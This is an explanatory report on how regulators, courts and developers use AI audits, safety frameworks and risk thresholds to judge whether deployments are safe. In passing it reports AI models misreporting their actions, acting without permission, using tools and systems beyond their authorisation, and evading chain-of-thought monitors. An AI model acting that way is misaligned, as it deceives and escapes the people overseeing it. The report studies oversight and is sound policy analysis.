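# How regulators, courts and civil society use AI audits to judge whether a deployment is safe

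## AI audits and the decision to deploy

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. Regulators, courts, customers and campaigners use audits to judge whether a deployment is safe. Deployment means making a system available to users or putting it to use. Audited systems range from software that sorts job applications to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. An auditor can report whether a system meets the standard, but someone else decides whether it goes into use, stays in use or comes off the market. The decision usually falls to the company that built or bought the system, and sometimes to a regulator or a judge.

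### Kinds of check

People in the field use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, often for the same piece of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them, using "assessment" as the general term. It defines verification as checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluation as any measurement or analysis of a system or of the organisation running it. This section uses "evaluation" more narrowly, to mean a test of what a system does, such as giving a model 200 hacking exercises and counting how many it solves. An evaluation in this sense is one source of evidence for an audit. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on the conclusion. Certification adds a formal statement, usually a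 certificate or a mark, that a product or organisation meets a published standard.

Checks also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party check, a customer examines a supplier's system, as a bank might test a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner neither builds nor buys the system, though the developer may pay for the work.

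The argument for third parties is mostly about incentives. Brundage and colleagues write that a frontier developer pursues capability, speed and market share while also deciding when its own product is too risky to sell, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Several of them work for bodies that test models for developers, so they have a stake in the argument, but they also have some evidence for it. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then addressed. Outsiders can evidently find problems that insiders miss, but these cases don't show whether they could have delayed a release that the developer wanted.

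An independent audit can still rely on a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, sees value in outside assessment, but its survey of US proposals, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain very hard to build. Assessors also struggle to foresee how people will use or misuse a system.

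A system audit examines how one product behaves, while an organisational audit examines how the company works, including who can delay a launch, how well it guards its models against theft, and what happens internally when a test goes badly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, criminals could steal a model that refused every dangerous request in testing because the company secured its servers poorly. Harm can also come from a model that the developer uses only in-house, which a check timed to the public launch would miss.

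The last distinction is between compliance audits, which check whether a developer does what a law or its own published plan requires, and adequacy assessments, which judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough to keep risk acceptable. If a developer promises five tests before every release, a compliance auditor checks that it ran all five, while someone assessing adequacy asks whether those tests would reveal a danger. A company can fully comply with a weak plan, or break a strict one without putting anyone at much risk. Developers now publish documents that auditors can use to check compliance. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, explains how the company's practices line up with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. An auditor could check the company's conduct against each line of that document without assessing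 whether the practices in it are enough.

Much US state policy on frontier models starts from the phrase "trust but verify", which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, found the industry opaque in key areas. It proposed that companies publish how they assess and reduce risk, and that outsiders gain ways to check what the companies publish, including legal protection for third-party evaluators and whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. It endorsed no particular bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims about the risks and about how well the safeguards work. This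 goes further than checking that safeguards exist, but companies still choose which safeguards to build and how much risk to leave. The approach therefore covers most of the compliance question and only part of the adequacy question.

### Two imagined deployments

Suppose a retail chain receives 20,000 job applications a year and buys a tool that scores each one from 0 to 100. Recruiters read only the applications that score above 70. This deployment is unsafe if the tool screens out people of one sex, ethnic group or age, or people with a disability, more often than others for reasons unrelated to the job. It is also unsafe if the scores have no relation to how well people would do the work, because thousands of applicants are then rejected effectively at random. The harm to each person is limited, and it is hard to see because each applicant knows only about their own rejection, while the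 pattern appears only in the totals.

Suppose a developer plans to sell the public access to a frontier model that was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The deployment is unsafe if, with all the developer's safeguards in place, there is still too great a chance that a criminal uses the model to cripple a power grid, or that the model breaks into computers nobody asked it to access. Such harm may never happen, but it could be enormous. Strong hacking skills alone don't make the deployment unsafe, because defenders need the same skills to find and fix flaws.

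OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for handling dangerous capabilities, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

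The imagined model closely resembles GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI prepared for release in September 2026. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that most users would get a restricted version and that only a group of testers could at first use the model for advanced hacking work. One model can therefore have two deployments, and a person could reasonably call only one of them safe.

### From criterion to consequence

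Getting from a check to a decision takes several steps, and different people may be responsible for each. The steps below use the hiring tool as an example.

1. Someone sets an acceptance criterion, the condition that the deployment must meet. It might be a limit on the gap between the shares of men and women who pass the screen.
2. The auditor gets access. Black-box access means being able only to query the system, here by submitting applications and reading the scores. White-box access extends to the system's weights (the learned numbers inside it) and its internal workings. The employer's records and staff matter as well.
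3. The auditor gathers evidence, such as test results, past decisions, documents and interviews.
4. The auditor forms an opinion on whether the evidence meets the criterion, and how firmly. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are a scale for that firmness. An auditor who passes an unsafe deployment has given a false clearance; one who fails a safe deployment has raised a false alarm.
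5. A decision-maker allows the deployment, restricts it or stops it.
6. A legal consequence follows, or none does. It could be a fine, an order to withdraw the tool, or a stronger case for a rejected applicant who sues.
7. Someone looks again later. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the software and its users change, and they want conclusions to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail.

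Mistakes at one stage of an audit carry over to the next. A bad tool will pass even careful testing if the criterion is too lax, and a damning audit opinion changes little if nobody has the power or the will to act on it.

The step from an auditor's opinion to a decision is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an auditor reports that an employer's AI tool scores 30% of men and 21% of women above the cut-off of 70. The employer could drop the tool, lower the cut-off, or keep using the tool unchanged and argue that the scores reflect the demands of the job. A regulator with the same report might open a case, and a judge might give the report a great deal of weight or hardly any. All of them have to consider things outside the auditor's brief, such as what the employer would use instead and what the law permits.

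Frontier models raise the same difficulty more acutely. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Most of that evidence came from tests in which researchers had told the model to try. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. No formula converts these two findings into a decision about deployment, so somebody has to judge how much it matters that a model can evade monitors when told to, if its ordinary behaviour has improved.

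A certifier's opinion is closer to a decision when the law requires a certificate before a product can be sold, because a refusal to certify then keeps the product off the market. Even then, the certifier applies a condition that legislators chose.

### Who decides by default: GPT-6.1 Astra

Unless a law provides otherwise, the developer decides whether to deploy a model. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its model. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

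The fullest account of the reasons is *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report that draws on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had done poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want of it, and was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Yet it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult work unaided, and the strength and the weakness seem related. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the model had grown more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against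 unauthorised behaviour.

Jain judged that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI set that bar, its own researchers ran the tests, and the company decided whether to release the model. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes a similar arrangement for the dangers it covers. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the framework's 2025 version, third parties test a model or its safeguards if OpenAI deems that the deployment warrants it.

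The company can also change its own safety standards. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The rewrite may well have been an improvement, since a plan from early 2025 could hardly cover all of this, but OpenAI was still the one deciding what to change.

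The company deserves some credit for giving up a flagship product, days or weeks before launch, because its own staff raised concerns. But the shelving does not prove that self-regulation works, because the circumstances were unusual. Beaumont notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The public also hears only about the failures that a company chooses to discuss. A model that meets the company's standard but would have failed a stricter one goes on sale, and outsiders cannot tell it from a model that would have passed both.

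### How outside checks developed

Outsiders carried out most early audits of algorithms, uninvited. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica compared the risk scores that US courts used for defendants with what those defendants later did, and in 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis products on people of different skin tones. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 required audits of some hiring tools. Scrutiny of frontier models relied instead on voluntary commitments, which developers made at government summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Government institutes in Britain and the United States began testing models before release, with the developers' agreement. Companies also wrote their own safety policies, and OpenAI (2025) dates the first version of its Preparedness Framework to December 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety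 Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later counted 12 companies whose policies included deployment safeguards and nine whose policies included capability thresholds.

Legislators then began turning the promises into legal duties. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. That September, Newsom vetoed a California bill, SB 1047, and commissioned the "trust but verify" report. In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York passed its RAISE Act, both built largely around disclosure. Illinois has since passed its own law. By 2026 the risks had become less hypothetical. Singer and colleagues point to models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without authorisation. Interest moved from what companies disclose to who checks it, and by September the Center for Democracy and Technology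 was surveying state and federal bills (among them the FRONTIER Act), executive actions and industry plans for third-party assessment. Some developers have let in outside assessors without waiting for a law. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

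## The standard an audit applies: what counts as safe enough

The acceptance criterion determines what passing an audit can prove about a deployment. Auditors use four kinds of criteria: the developer's own plan, a law or technical standard, a limit on risk or on what a model can do, and a comparison of benefits with risks. A model could satisfy its developer's plan but fail the comparison of benefits with risks, even if everyone agreed on the test results.

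### The developer's own plan

Passing an audit against its own plan shows that a developer did what it said it would do. This has some value, since a developer faces few consequences for breaking a promise that nobody checks.

But many plans commit the companies that wrote them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the plans of 12 frontier developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The plans often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, and "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. If a plan says that the company may consider a pause when a risk becomes severe, managers could discuss a pause briefly and then release the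 model, and an auditor would have no breach to report.

These scores measure commitments on paper, so a low score doesn't show that a company behaves recklessly. It also isn't obvious that a young industry should match aviation's paperwork. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so firmer plans were clearly possible.

Penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks can encourage them to write weaker ones. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for such a breach. New York's RAISE Act also makes it a violation, and Josephine Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that this rewards developers for minimising the risk of a bad compliance finding instead of the risk of catastrophe. A developer can avoid almost all grounds for a fine by promising to act "as appropriate" instead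 of committing to 40 specific measures, each of which it could be fined for breaking.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would partly correct this. It would require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. It would also have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for those frameworks, which could rule out the least substantive ones. Each developer would still choose the risk thresholds in its framework.

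A developer can also change the plan. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the institute GovAI, report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It also turned some future safeguards, including protection against state-backed theft of its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund came to see the change as better than keeping a promise the company would not honour, and they note that the old plan gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They add that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Even so, conduct that would have breached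 the old plan could comply with the new one.

Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a third party reviews the company's compliance about once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a clean result would show that Anthropic had followed its main procedures, but not whether its models were safe to release.

### Laws and technical standards

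When an audit's criterion comes from a law or a technical standard, a pass shows that the system or the company meets a condition the developer could not simply set for itself. Whether the deployment is safe then depends on how well the rule covers the danger. Suppose a rule for hiring tools sets a minimum impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. A tool that scored thousands of applicants at random would probably pass because it would select men and women at about the same rate, but its scores would be useless for judging who could do the job.

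Some standards apply to the organisation rather than the product. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, lists objectives such as accountability and sufficient expertise. A certificate under such a standard is some evidence of how a company is run, but little evidence of how a particular model behaves. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and were designed for narrow systems.

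For many products, the EU relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that companies can follow to show that they meet the law. For general-purpose models, it also has a code of practice, under which developers should set criteria for acceptable risk and add a safety margin. The margin should allow for tests that miss a capability, safeguards that users get around, and models that improve after the assessment. The code leaves the form of the risk estimate fairly open, so one developer could give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, while another could call the risk "moderate". An outsider could check far more of the first developer's reasoning.

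Legislators can also leave the central term undefined. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require companies to evaluate their models for severe risks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the proposal line by line and found no definition of "severe risk", although the rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. Researchers also do not agree on how to measure loss of control, one of the dangers the proposal covers. Under such a law, whoever later supplied the definition and the measurements would set the standard.

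### Risk limits and capability thresholds

Older industries often put a number on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, safety engineers commonly apply the ALARP principle, which requires a company to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Passing an audit against such a limit shows that the estimated risk is below it, which is a much stronger result than compliance with a plan, provided the estimate is believable.

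Aircraft engineers work out how each part can fail, estimate how often it does so from tests and service records, and combine the figures. They need these estimates because nobody can fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before selling it. Investigators then study accidents and correct the estimates. Frontier AI has no comparable record. Ziosi and colleagues note, for example, that researchers lack relevant historical data on loss of control. A new model may also behave differently from the one before it, so a year without disaster is only weak evidence that the next release is safe, and criminals, unlike mechanical faults, adapt to safeguards. Stelling and colleagues add that the harm might be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from a series of smaller accidents. A hiring tool is easier to check against a numerical threshold, because it makes thousands of decisions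 a year that an auditor can count.

Frontier developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for hacking are examples. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another covers models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A pass means either that testers did not find the dangerous ability or that the model crossed the threshold and the developer added the safeguards its plan calls for.

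Neither kind of pass gives the probability of harm, which depends on factors such as how many people want to misuse the model, what else they would need and how well the safeguards hold. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds are also a poor fit for harms that tests of ability don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. The wording of thresholds can also be vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises the phrase "meaningful uplift", a common way to describe the help a model gives to someone building a biological weapon, because without a number it can't be enforced consistently. If a model raised an amateur's chance of success from 1% to 2%, auditors could disagree about whether the increase was meaningful, since it is a doubling but only one percentage point.

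Some developers avoid an absolute limit by measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. European transport regulators use a similar idea when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But AI companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models, and those baselines change over time. If each release were 10% riskier than the one before and developers accepted each increase, the risk after ten releases would be about 2.6 times the original level, even though no single audit would have found a large increase.

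Campaigners for "red lines" want fixed limits on universally unacceptable risks, an idea with roots in arms control and humanitarian law. Under this approach, a model's benefits cannot justify crossing a red line.

### Benefits against risks

The FRONTIER Act allows for that argument. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a frontier model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors licensed by the government, would apply this benchmark to the very largest developers. An IVO would therefore assess adequacy, while the yearly third-party check would remain a compliance audit.

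The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
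- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose criminals used a model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each. The losses would total $2 billion, but they would probably not count under the FRONTIER Act's definition because they came from a million separate incidents. Schwab objects that the RAISE Act, which has a similar definition, leaves out diffuse harms such as large-scale fraud and disinformation. The FRONTIER Act also puts no matching limit on benefits, so a verifier could count every hour a model saved an office worker but would exclude most everyday harm.

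Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the expected loss as long as the probability is below the break-even probability, which is $20 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 2%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
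|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $19 billion |
| 2% | $20 billion | $0 |
| 5% | $50 billion | −$30 billion |

If the best available audit can only place the probability between 0.1% and 5%, it cannot show whether the model would be a large net gain or a large net loss. Taking an average doesn't help much. The ordinary average of the two ends is 2.55%, which fails. The geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 0.7%, which passes. A higher estimate of the benefits could also change the answer, because at $60 billion the break-even probability rises to 6% and the whole range passes.

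The bill's definition does not specify how sure a verifier must be. A strict reader might take "ensure" to mean that the whole range must lie below 2%, in which case the developer would have to add safeguards or find better evidence, while a lenient reader might accept a best guess of 1%. The calculation also treats a 2% chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $20 billion, though a country could absorb the certain loss much more easily. It also requires someone to put a price on deaths. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions under this much uncertainty, partly because some harms are hard to quantify.

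The developer and its customers would receive much of the $20 billion, while the catastrophe could harm people who had never used the model. Suppose the developer would keep $8 billion as profit, and the whole company is worth $100 billion. Its shareholders could lose no more than that, however great the damage. Considering money alone, they would expect to gain from the release at any probability of catastrophe below 8%, four times the break-even figure for society.

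This lends some support to the main complaint in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI objects that the bill leaves developers to perform the cost-benefit analysis and decide on release, although they have a strong incentive to release risky systems. The IVO's assessment would be a check on the largest companies, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer would still make the first decision to release. Anthropic already makes such decisions under its own policy, which requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final determination.

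### Safety cases and the burden of proof

When the evidence only places the probability between 0.1% and 5%, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The evidence can't show whether the probability is above or below 2%, so a developer that must prove it is below 2% fails, while the model stays on sale if a regulator must prove it is above 2%.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, and the burden of making it falls on the developer. For the imagined model from the previous section, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, the developer would start with a precise claim, for example that releasing the model to the public with certain safeguards will not make a crippling attack on a power grid significantly more likely. It would then break that claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. Stelling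 and colleagues describe three common lines of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Because this model has the ability, the developer would have to rely on its safeguards against criminals and show, say, that skilled testers had tried for weeks to get around them and failed. An auditor would look for the weakest step in the argument, and a gap in the evidence would count against release.

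Anthropic's policy recommends a similar standard for the whole industry. At each of its capability thresholds, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, or that its systems will not commit dangerous sabotage. The company says it cannot commit to this standard on its own, but it does publish its own assessments. Its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, examined how much catastrophic risk its systems posed, given their capabilities and safeguards.

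A convincing safety case shows that the developer has addressed the dangers people thought of, but it cannot rule out others. Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create a false sense of safety where risks are numerous or hard to model. Engineers developed the method for mature technologies, and frontier AI is far from mature. Even so, a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, unlike a bare statement that a model is safe.

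Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, a developer ordered to suspend a model could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary of Commerce would bear the burden of justifying the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. That protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it also means that a model would tend to stay in use when little is known about its risks.

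### Who should set the line

The argument for having the legislature set the standard is that the public should consent to the risk. Accepting a small chance of mass death in return for economic gains is a political choice, and voters can remove the people who make it. OpenAI itself argues in its proposal that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Khan replies that lawmakers would need their own expertise to do this, since approving a company's draft would hardly be a democratic choice.

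Statutes are slow to change, however. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in an essay supporting the FRONTIER Act that technical standards written into law would soon have the wrong numbers or stop applying. The bill itself has this problem. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets an official raise that figure but not lower it. A dangerous model that needed less computing power could therefore fall outside the bill, a gap King wants Congress to fix.

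An agency can revise its rules faster, and there is precedent for letting one set the standard. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in US aviation. Government can also draw on classified intelligence and weapons expertise that companies lack. Khan notes that an agency must generally consult the public and give reasons before it changes a binding rule, which offers some protection against capture by the companies it regulates. The two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, disagree about how much power the government should have. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. OpenAI's proposal of the same month would have the government evaluate models before release but would not let it block them.

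Standards bodies could give every developer the same safety standard. They bring together specialists from companies, universities and government, and their standards can apply across borders, which matters because people use the same AI systems in many countries. But these bodies work best once experts agree on what to measure, and experts haven't yet agreed on that for loss of control.

King prefers licensed private verifiers. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which government sets the objectives and private regulators compete to achieve them. Verifiers could hire people who know the technology and update their methods as models change. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent assessor, and expects the threat of losing a licence to deter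 sloppy work. Competition seems the weaker incentive, because a developer choosing its own verifier may also want a lenient one.

Developers can claim to know their models best and to learn of new dangers first. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need, which favours leaving room for judgement. Yet the company, which writes its own standard, concedes in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

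Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would set the general test, that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements and license the verifiers, each verifier would propose its own metrics for the department's approval, and each developer would choose the thresholds in its framework. It is sensible to leave technical choices to people who can revise them. But how sure a verifier must be and whose benefits count are questions as political as any in the bill, and Congress would leave them to the department and the verifiers. Unless the department settled them in its rules, one licensed verifier could pass a model that another failed on the same evidence.

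## From test results to a verdict

An auditor with a settled criterion and a full set of test results can still pass an unsafe deployment (a false clearance) or fail a safe one (a false alarm). A stricter audit usually produces fewer false clearances and more false alarms, so anyone who relies on a verdict needs to know roughly how often each mistake happens and how serious it is.

### Counting the mistakes

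Suppose 1,000 deployments go through the same audit, and 10% of them are unsafe. The audit catches 80% of the unsafe deployments and passes 90% of the safe ones.

| Result | Unsafe | Safe | Total | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
| Fail | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |

A pass lowers the chance that a deployment is unsafe from 10% to 2.4%, and a fail raises it to 47%. Slightly more than half of the deployments that fail are therefore safe, even though the audit passes 90% of safe deployments. This happens because safe deployments outnumber unsafe ones by nine to one. Out of 1,000 deployments, the audit fails 90 of the 900 safe ones and 80 of the 100 unsafe ones.

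The figures depend heavily on how many of the deployments are unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, the same audit would fail 107 of the 1,000, of which 8 would be unsafe and 99 safe. A regulator who saw 99 false alarms might think the auditor incompetent rather than see that the industry was careful.

Companies can also take advantage of an audit's mistakes by getting another audit. Suppose the owners of the 170 failed deployments change nothing and go to a second auditor with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's. Another 16 unsafe deployments and 81 safe ones would pass. Of the 927 cleared deployments, 36 would then be unsafe, or 3.9% instead of 2.4%. A rule that requires a passing audit therefore needs to cover what happens to earlier failures.

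Nobody knows how often audits of frontier models reach the wrong verdict. Measuring how many unsafe deployments an audit catches requires a set of deployments known to be unsafe, and catastrophes are too rare to provide one. Researchers can plant faults in a model and see whether auditors find them, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

### When to clear a deployment

A 2.4% chance that a deployment is unsafe could be acceptable or far too high, depending on the costs. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the deployment is unsafe. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, and C the cost of a false clearance. If a decision-maker clears the deployment, the expected cost of being wrong is p × C. If they stop it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Clearing it is the cheaper choice when

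p × C < (1 − p) × A

which rearranges to

p < A / (A + C)

If a false clearance is 40 times as bad as a false alarm, the highest acceptable chance that a deployment is unsafe is 1/41, or 2.44%. A deployment that passes the imagined audit has a 2.41% chance of being unsafe, so it barely qualifies for clearance.

Small changes in the assumptions would reverse that decision. If 12% of deployments were unsafe instead of 10%, 816 would pass and 24 of them (2.9%) would be unsafe, which is over the limit even though the auditor's tests and result are the same. If the audit caught 79% of unsafe deployments instead of 80%, the figure would be 2.5%, also over the limit. No one could measure either quantity that precisely for a frontier model. When the estimate is this close to the limit, the decision depends on the assumptions, so an auditor should state them.

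The cost ratio also determines whether the audit is any use:

| Cost of false alarm to false clearance | Limit | No audit (10% unsafe) | After a pass (2.4%) | After a fail (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 1 to 5 | 16.7% | Clear | Clear | Stop |
| 1 to 40 | 2.44% | Stop | Clear | Stop |
| 1 to 100 | 0.99% | Stop | Stop | Stop |

At 1 to 1 the decision-maker would clear every deployment and at 1 to 100 they would clear none, so the audit would be a waste of money in both cases. To be useful at 1 to 100, the audit would have to catch about 92% of unsafe deployments, if it still passed 90% of the safe ones.

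The same rule gives the break-even probability when comparing benefits with risks. In the earlier example, a false alarm costs the $20 billion in benefits, and a false clearance costs $980 billion, which is the $1 trillion in damage minus those benefits. The limit is again 2%.

But decision-makers often have more than two options. Suppose that releasing a model only to vetted users would halve its benefits but cut the possible damage by three quarters. If a false alarm about the full release counts as a loss of 1 and a false clearance as a loss of 40, the losses for the restricted release would be 0.5 and 10. The limit would rise to 4.8%, and the deployment with a 2.9% chance of being unsafe could go ahead in this form. Decision-makers couldn't see this from a bare "pass" or "fail", which is one reason for auditors to report a probability, or at least a range, along with the verdict.

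### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester runs a model 3,000 times and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the tester may have missed rare failures by chance. If the rate is r, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 1 in 1,000 in this example. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

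After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to ten failures a day would take 3 million clean tests. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

Ten thousand rude replies a day might be tolerable, but one working attack on a power grid would not be. For the worst harms, no realistic number of passed tests is enough to show that a deployment is safe. The developer also has to show why a failure would not lead to the harm, for example because a second safeguard would stop it.

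The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A tester might produce 3,000 prompts by rewording 25 situations 120 times each. If the rewording never changes how the model behaves, the tester has effectively run 25 tests, and the bound is about 12%.

Statistics work better for systems that make many decisions of the same kind. For example, the hiring tool scores 30% of men and 21% of women above the cut-off. If those figures come from 100 men and 100 women, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 3 points in women's favour to 21 points in men's, so the auditor can't rule out chance. With 10,000 of each, the interval is about 8 to 10 points in men's favour. The auditor can then be nearly certain that the gap exists, but the test doesn't establish whether it is justified.

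### Where real tests fall short

These calculations assume that a test measures what the auditor thinks it measures, and that the result still holds when people use the system. Anthropic's developers rely on both assumptions when they decide whether a model is ready to deploy. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that good safety tests are hard to build and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

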